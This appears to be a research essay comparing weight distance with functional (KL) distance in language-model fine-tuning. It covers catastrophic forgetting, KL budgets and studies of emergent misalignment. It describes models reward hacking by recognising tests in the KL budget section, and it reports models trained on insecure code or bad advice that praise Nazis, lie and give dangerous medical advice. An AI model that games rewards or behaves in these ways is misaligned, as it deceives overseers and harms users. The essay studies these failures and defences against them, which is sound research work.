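Rounding affects a model's behaviour as well as the count of weights that change. In reinforcement learning, a separate program usually writes the responses that training will score, using a bf16 copy of the weights rounded from the fp32 master copy. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, compared the two copies on 64 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. After one training step, the fp32 copy's accuracy rose from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 copy's accuracy stayed at 19% for three steps.

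The learning rate was 0.000001, and a typical update moves a weight by about that much. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, one such step covers a distance of about √(1.7 × 10⁹) × 0.000001, or 0.04. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, that is about 0.005% of the weight norm. Almost none of this change was visible in bf16. A gain this large from one step suggests that the model could already do most of the reasoning and needed only a small adjustment, but the example still shows that a model's answers can change a lot when its weights move very little.

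Over a longer run, the master and its rounded copy behave less and less alike. Gao and Gao measured the average size of ln(P/Q) per token (a word or word fragment), where P and Q are the probabilities the two copies assign it. This gap grew to between 0.10 and 0.16 on maths problems and to about 0.45 on the logic puzzles. A saved master could score 12 to 50 percentage points lower than its own rounded copy. Rounding shifts a weight by at most 1/256 of its size, so the distance between the two copies never exceeded 0.4% of the weight norm.

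To fix this, Gao and Gao round each weight up or down at random, with the odds set so that the rounded value equals the original on average, and compute the training loss on the same rounded copy. Random rounding never brings the copy closer to a given master than rounding to the nearest value does, because it sometimes picks the farther neighbour, yet the functional gap stayed at about 0.01. Ordinary rounding removes a consistent part of what training has learned, while random errors mostly cancel, as random weight changes do in the first-order formula.

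Learning was faster on most tasks, but Gao and Gao ran many configurations only once, on small models. Their results differ from those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that fp32 training made no difference to performance. Learning rates probably explain part of the disagreement, because Shenfeld and colleagues used rates at least ten times higher, which leave fewer updates below the rounding threshold.

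### RL's Razor and forgetting

When a developer fine-tunes a model on a new task, the model often gets worse at things it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure of change that predicts how much a model forgets. Their study is one of the few that directly compare weight distance with functional distance.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The supervised fine-tuning used answers from stronger models for the maths and chemistry questions. The reinforcement learning used a simple success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty, and for the language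 models it mostly used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt.

To measure forgetting, the team tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

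Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only by losing old abilities. The difference was greatest in maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same trade-off on models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

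Earlier researchers had proposed the size of the weight change, the sparsity of the updates and the rank of the gradient as explanations for forgetting. Testing every candidate on language models would have taken a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small three-layer network instead. It first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, with 500 images for each task. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, and likewise for odd ones. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. They saved about 500 models per method, which let them fit a curve relating each measure to the amount of forgetting.

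The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounted for. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The spectral norm of a weight change is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(before‖after) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(after‖before) on the new task | 0.93 |
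| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| L1 distance between weights | 0.34 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 distance between weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L1 distance between internal signals | 0.52 |
| L2 distance between internal signals | 0.55 |

Neither the sparsity nor the rank of the weight updates predicted forgetting, because in fp32 the updates were not sparse and every training method produced full-rank changes. Some networks moved far in weight space without forgetting, and others forgot after moving very little.

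In this experiment, some functional distances predicted a behavioural outcome that the weight measures predicted poorly, but the L2 distance between outputs did no better than two of the weight measures. The table omits plain L2 weight distance, the usual measure of how far training has travelled, though nothing in the other weight results suggests that it would have predicted the outcome well.

The result for the Fisher-weighted distance is surprising because this distance approximates the KL divergence on the old task's inputs when the weights change very little. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

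For the language models, a curve predicting forgetting from KL had a lower R² of 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. The table with the rival measures covers only the small network.

### Is KL the cause?

A correlation alone can't rule out that longer or harsher training raises KL and forgetting separately. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by choosing the training labels. Suppose the starting network sees an even digit and spreads its probability equally over the five even labels, which already counts as fully correct. If every even digit is labeled "0" for supervised training, the network has to reach a KL(after‖before) of ln 5, or about 1.6, to fit the labels, and its accuracy doesn't improve.

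The team therefore computed, for each image, the labels that gave perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence from the starting network. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In a second test, a network fine-tuned with supervised learning on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends mainly on the outputs a network learns to produce, rather than on the training algorithm.

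Shenfeld and colleagues also tested two features of reinforcement learning separately: training on the model's own responses and making bad ones less likely. On the chemistry task, a variant that learned only from the model's own correct responses did about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used good and bad examples written by other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The helpful feature was training on the model's own responses, which researchers call on-policy data.

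There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. Let p(S) be the probability that the starting model succeeds. Among all the distributions that always succeed, the closest in KL(after‖before) is the one that keeps the starting model's successful responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its distance is

KL(after‖before) = −ln p(S)

A model that succeeds once in four attempts is therefore 1.39 away from perfect performance, and one that succeeds once in a million is 13.8 away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward converges to the closest perfect solution if the set of possible models has a convenient shape, which they acknowledge neural networks generally don't have. The proof also concerns KL(after‖before), while the best predictor in the experiment was KL(before‖after), which is better at detecting lost behaviour.

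In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested other tasks, training Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. Models trained with reinforcement learning again forgot less, and on-policy data again seemed to be the reason.

One of their experiments is harder to reconcile with RL's Razor. They let each starting model write responses, kept the correct ones and ran supervised fine-tuning on them. By the formula above, these responses are samples from the closest perfect distribution, yet the models lost much more of their old abilities than models that made similar gains through reinforcement learning. Lowering the learning rate reduced this forgetting but left the models short of the target performance.

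A likely reason is that supervised training repeats the same set of responses, so a model can become nearly certain of them and end up far from the distribution that produced them. Chen and colleagues found that having the model write new responses at the start of every epoch greatly reduced forgetting, which fits this explanation. KL measurements on these models would show whether they forgot more because they had moved further in function, or whether Shenfeld and colleagues' relationship does not hold here.

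Chen and colleagues explain the difference using another KL divergence, between the model and an ideal model that has both the old abilities and the new one. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(ideal‖model), and reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖ideal). (Both papers use the term "forward KL", but for different comparisons.) In a simulation with one bell curve as the model, the supervised objective caused slightly less forgetting. It lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old abilities, while the reinforcement-learning objective lost 0.70. With two bell curves, one for old abilities and one for new, the supervised objective lost 0.12 and the reinforcement-learning objective lost almost nothing. They consider the second case closer to a real language model, though both are very simple.

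### KL budgets

If functional change predicts damage, a natural response is to limit it. Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, both for stability and to discourage models from exploiting the reward. The training objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(P‖P₀)

where P₀ is the starting model, P is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. As Chen and colleagues note, the best possible solution has a simple form:

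P(y) = P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues tried, every response with a reward of 1 becomes e²⁰ (about 485 million) times more likely relative to those with a reward of 0. The penalty is therefore weak, which may be why removing it changed little in their experiments, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

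Under the formula, the coding model can end up mostly recognising tests on problems it rarely solves honestly. Suppose the starting model solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts and writes a test-recognising program in 0.1%. Both earn the reward, so the penalised optimum keeps their ratio, and about 0.5% of its responses recognise the tests. If honest solutions make up only 0.01% of attempts on a harder problem and test-recognising programs still make up 0.1%, that share rises to about 91%. The KL for the harder problem is about 6.8 per response, or less than 0.014 per word in a 500-word response. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.34, while the reward rises by nearly 1.

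So a model can adopt a loophole while staying close to its starting function, by the measure that best describes what reinforcement learning does, if the loophole is the nearest way to earn the reward. This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, which requires the model to produce the loophole at least occasionally, as it would here.

Limits on single steps are even weaker. Zhu and colleagues argue that on-policy reinforcement learning keeps the KL of each update small, and common algorithms also limit how much a response's probability can usefully change from the previous version of the model. Neither limits the total distance from the original model. By the Fisher formula, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so 100 steps with a KL of 0.0001 each would give a total KL of about 1 if they all went in the same direction, and about 0.01 if their directions were unrelated.

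### The choice of inputs

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on the new task because nobody can list everything a pretrained model can do. A developer can therefore track it during training without any old data. But KL divergence on the new task's inputs doesn't limit how much the outputs change on other inputs, so the prediction about old abilities rests on an observed pattern. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they can't yet explain why a shift on one task should disrupt performance on another, and that the largest models remain untested.

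They also measured the loss of old abilities, not whether training had added an unwanted one. Their best predictor, KL(before‖after), is the worse of the two KL directions at detecting added behaviour, so a developer who monitored only that could easily mistake a new loophole for ordinary progress on the task. And if narrow training changes a model's answers to unrelated questions, a KL computed on the training task will reflect the change only indirectly, if at all.

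## Emergent misalignment as a test of weight distance

Narrow training can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests that the assistant answers with insecure code, without mentioning the flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, list praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among them. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment. (A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions.)

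To measure emergent misalignment, researchers have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

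Betley's team also ran two controls, one with secure code and one where the user asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause.

The effect depends on the model and the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor properties of the training data, such as response length, strongly affect the results. Other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice, produce the effect more reliably in smaller models, which makes it practical to study the weights closely.

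### A narrow solution and a general one

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its examples by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or by becoming misaligned in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares these outcomes. In its experiments, a 48-layer chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time and bad advice on medical questions about 60% of the time.

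They then tried to train a model that learned only the medical part. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work well. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. At about a twelfth, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A penalty on functional change worked better. The team had GPT-4o rewrite each medical example as a similar one in another domain, such as finance, with a good answer and a bad one. They then trained the model to minimise

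loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL on advice in other domains

where the KL is measured from the original chat model and λ is the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The team trained narrow and general solutions as rank-1 LoRA adapters, rank-32 LoRA adapters and steering vectors, each acting on a single middle layer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's signals whatever the input. It is equivalent to a new constant term in the network, so its length is exactly the weight distance from the chat model.

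Some models trained with a weaker penalty (a smaller λ) also gave no misaligned answers, but scaling up their weight change produced emergent misalignment. Training had moved the weights in the direction of general misalignment, but not far enough to show in the answers. With a strong enough penalty, scaling up the change did not produce emergent misalignment.

Training for many epochs on very few examples also produced a narrow solution. About 4 examples were enough for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 one. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

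### The general solution is closer in weights

Soligo and colleagues compared the solutions at equal distances by multiplying each final weight change by a range of constants and measuring the loss on the medical training data at each length. The general solution typically reached its lowest loss at a shorter length than the narrow one. Its lowest loss was also lower than the narrow solution's.

They also tested how well each solution survived random changes. If x is the fine-tuned vector or adapter matrix, the changed version is

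x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y has the same length as x, the change leaves the length alone and only turns the vector, with a cosine similarity of √(1 − ε²) to the original. At ε = 0.3, the cosine is about 0.95. In all three forms, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster as ε grew.

The order was reversed for functional distance. The general solution's KL divergence from the chat model was about twice the narrow solution's, on both general and medical questions. For weight changes of the same length, the general solution also affected the model's predictions on pretraining text more.

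The solution nearest to the chat model in weights therefore changed the model's behaviour most widely. Training found this solution, as it should if it finds only solutions that are nearby in weights. Someone who assumed that a short weight distance meant a modest change in behaviour would have picked the wrong model as the safer one.

The KL penalty explains part of the loss gap, because it pulls training away from whatever would minimise the medical loss alone. In a more informative experiment, the team took models that had already learned the narrow solution, which gave bad medical advice and nothing worse, then removed the penalty and continued training. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters moved back to the general solution. In Carlsmith's sense, the nearest solution is whichever one gradient descent will produce, so the general solution was nearest from the narrow solution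 as well as from the original starting point.

PCA can also miss directions that matter for function. Three principal components captured 79% of the variance in the paths of the steering vectors, but a vector rebuilt from those three did not reproduce the misaligned behaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raise the rate to push training out of a local minimum. No schedule clearly produced better broad behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They note that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce emergent misalignment.

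Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late, though it might be expected to appear early if the general solution is closer. They saved checkpoints while models learned to write insecure code. At the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable, the models had already learned 93% of the task on average. Misalignment may appear late because judged answers, like held-out accuracy in grokking, change only after the underlying probabilities have shifted far enough.

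Nadaf measured those probabilities directly by testing how strongly a model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one on unrelated questions. The first training step on insecure code already shifted this preference towards misaligned answers, about 7% more than the first step on the same code with the educational requests. But the first step on harmless chat data shifted it at least as much as insecure code did. Most of the early shift is therefore not specific to misalignment, and it is unclear when the general solution begins to form.

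### Why a narrow rule might cost more

Soligo and colleagues have suggested why the general solution fits medical data better, though they had not tested the idea. A narrow model has to give bad advice only when the question is medical. If it fails to recognise a medical question, it gives the bad answer in the training data a very low probability, which greatly increases the cross-entropy loss. A generally misaligned model avoids this error because it doesn't need to recognise medical questions.

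Suppose a general model gives the training answer a probability of 0.95 on every question. A narrow model gives it a probability of 1 on 99 questions out of 100, and 0.001 on the one it fails to classify as medical. The narrow model has a higher average probability (0.99 against 0.95) but also a higher average loss (0.069 against 0.051).

Having to check whether a question is medical can raise a model's loss even if the check never fails outright. Language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a model could treat doubtful ones as medical without starting to praise dictators. But a question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and a model that is 95% sure it should give bad advice can't fully commit to it, which adds about 0.05 to its loss on that question, whereas the general model can be fully confident every time.

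If this explanation is right, a narrow model should be less confident in its bad answers to borderline questions than to plainly medical ones, and a general model should show little difference. The steering vectors would make a good test because the vector is the same for every question, so any difference between questions must come from how the later layers respond to the vector.

Even if the prediction holds, it does not explain why a general solution would need only a small change in weights. That would require the model to already have a compact way to represent being bad in general. Many people, and apparently many researchers, would not have put insecure code and praise for dictators in the same category. One common hypothesis is that pretraining gives a model representations of many kinds of character, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens a harmful one. *Not All Misalignment Is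 Alike* (2026) describes the question of why narrow data generalises so broadly as still contested.

### Shared directions across datasets

If different narrow datasets all lead to the same general solution, they should move the weights in similar directions, and there is some evidence that they do. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports Fierro and Roger's finding that weight updates which cause emergent misalignment line up with shared directions in weight space. Schreiber and Goldstein add that the cosine similarity between a model's weight updates and such a direction can be used to detect emergent misalignment during training without testing the model's behaviour, although the evidence covers only models with about 7 billion weights. They also cite Arturi and colleagues' finding that different harmful tasks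 converge on a shared weight subspace in models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

These results suggest that the direction of a weight change is a better warning sign of misalignment than its length. Two models can be equally far from their starting point when only one has moved towards misalignment. Measuring direction still requires a suitable baseline, because unrelated fine-tuning runs can also move the weights in partly the same direction.

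Nadaf compared three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, with matched random adapters as a baseline. The comparison used shifts in the models' internal signals, not their weights. On an index of how closely the three shifts agreed, the models averaged 0.90 and the random adapters scored 0.11. Chance alone would give 0.014, so comparing the models only with chance would have exaggerated their agreement.

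Nadaf also measured how sharply a behavioural loss curves along a set of weight directions built from the three models' updates. The total curvature was about seven times that of a matched random set. Since the loss grows with the square of the distance for small moves, a move along these directions could on average be about 2.6 times shorter than one along the random set and have the same effect. This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution has a large effect for its length. Nadaf is an independent researcher who worked alone and studied one model with 14 billion weights, so the figures need replication.

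Orgad and colleagues identified individual weights that contribute to emergent misalignment. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on harmful responses to estimate how the loss would change if the weight were zero. Before fine-tuning the model on harmful advice, they zeroed the weights that most supported harmful responses, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This reduced emergent misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In most cases, zeroing weights identified from one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Zeroing random weights had no such effect.

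In a separate experiment, Orgad and colleagues zeroed only 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights, which made the model much less able to comply with harmful requests. If the zeroed weights were of typical size, zeroing 0.001% of the model's weights would move the network by about 0.3% of its weight norm.

However, blocking a direction in weight space is not always enough. Nadaf extracted directions corresponding to a reckless character from the original model's internal signals. Removing them from the signals throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The major drawback was that the model no longer learned to give the narrow bad advice either.

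Nadaf then removed the same directions from the weight gradient, so that the weights could not change along them. The rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison is not exact. Nadaf also tried editing these directions out of finished weights, which failed, and attributes the failure to the directions overlapping only about as much as chance would predict with those along which misalignment is written.

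### Penalising distance during training

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models want to prevent emergent misalignment without blocking legitimate uses. They can try to keep the model close to its starting point, but the result depends on which distance they penalise. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared two distance penalties with three other methods in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice.

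The first penalty was the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the training data. The second, called LDIFS, was the squared L2 distance between the two models' internal signals at every fifth layer. The other methods were:

- steering with a persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the signals during training so that the weights don't need to learn it;
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant;
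- interleaving, which mixes in 5% of ordinary chat examples, chosen because misaligned models find them much less likely than aligned models do.

The table averages the results over the four datasets.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% |
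| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving with selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated general misalignment, but the feature-distance penalty did almost nothing at the strength the team chose, possibly because general misalignment requires only a small shift in the internal signals, which an L2 penalty barely discourages. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, L2 distance between internal signals also predicted forgetting much less well than KL did.

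The KL penalty also roughly halved the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. That behaviour was giving bad advice, which Kaczér and colleagues used to represent any narrow skill a customer might want. They also tested a harmless skill by teaching models algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped. On the three harder versions, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty stayed at 0–1%, no better than the untrained model. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

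The choice of reference inputs explains much of the difference from Soligo and colleagues' result. Kaczér and colleagues computed KL on the training data, so the penalty opposed the change that the task required. Soligo and colleagues computed it on other subjects, which left the model free to change its medical answers. Their penalty is more precise, but someone has to decide in advance on which subjects the model's answers should stay the same. The penalty also has to stay in place, because their narrow models became generally misaligned once training continued without it.

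None of the five methods penalises weight distance. Soligo and colleagues' comparison suggests that such a penalty could favour the wrong solution, the general one, because it had the lower loss at a shorter length. None of these studies tested this directly.

Moving the weights less can still help if training stops before the misalignment shows. In 5 of the 7 runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of task performance. In GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. But under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights behaved much like the fully trained one, whereas an early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as well as its control trained on secure code. In the Qwen3 model, stopping early seems to have hidden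 some of the misalignment without preventing it.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem with other defences. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when they made the prompts resemble the insecure-code examples by adding an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

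In another of their experiments, the team trained the model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person said they were bored on a fishing trip. A functional distance measured on the standard questions would have been close to zero for this behaviour, and researchers could choose the questions that revealed it only because they knew what was in the training data.
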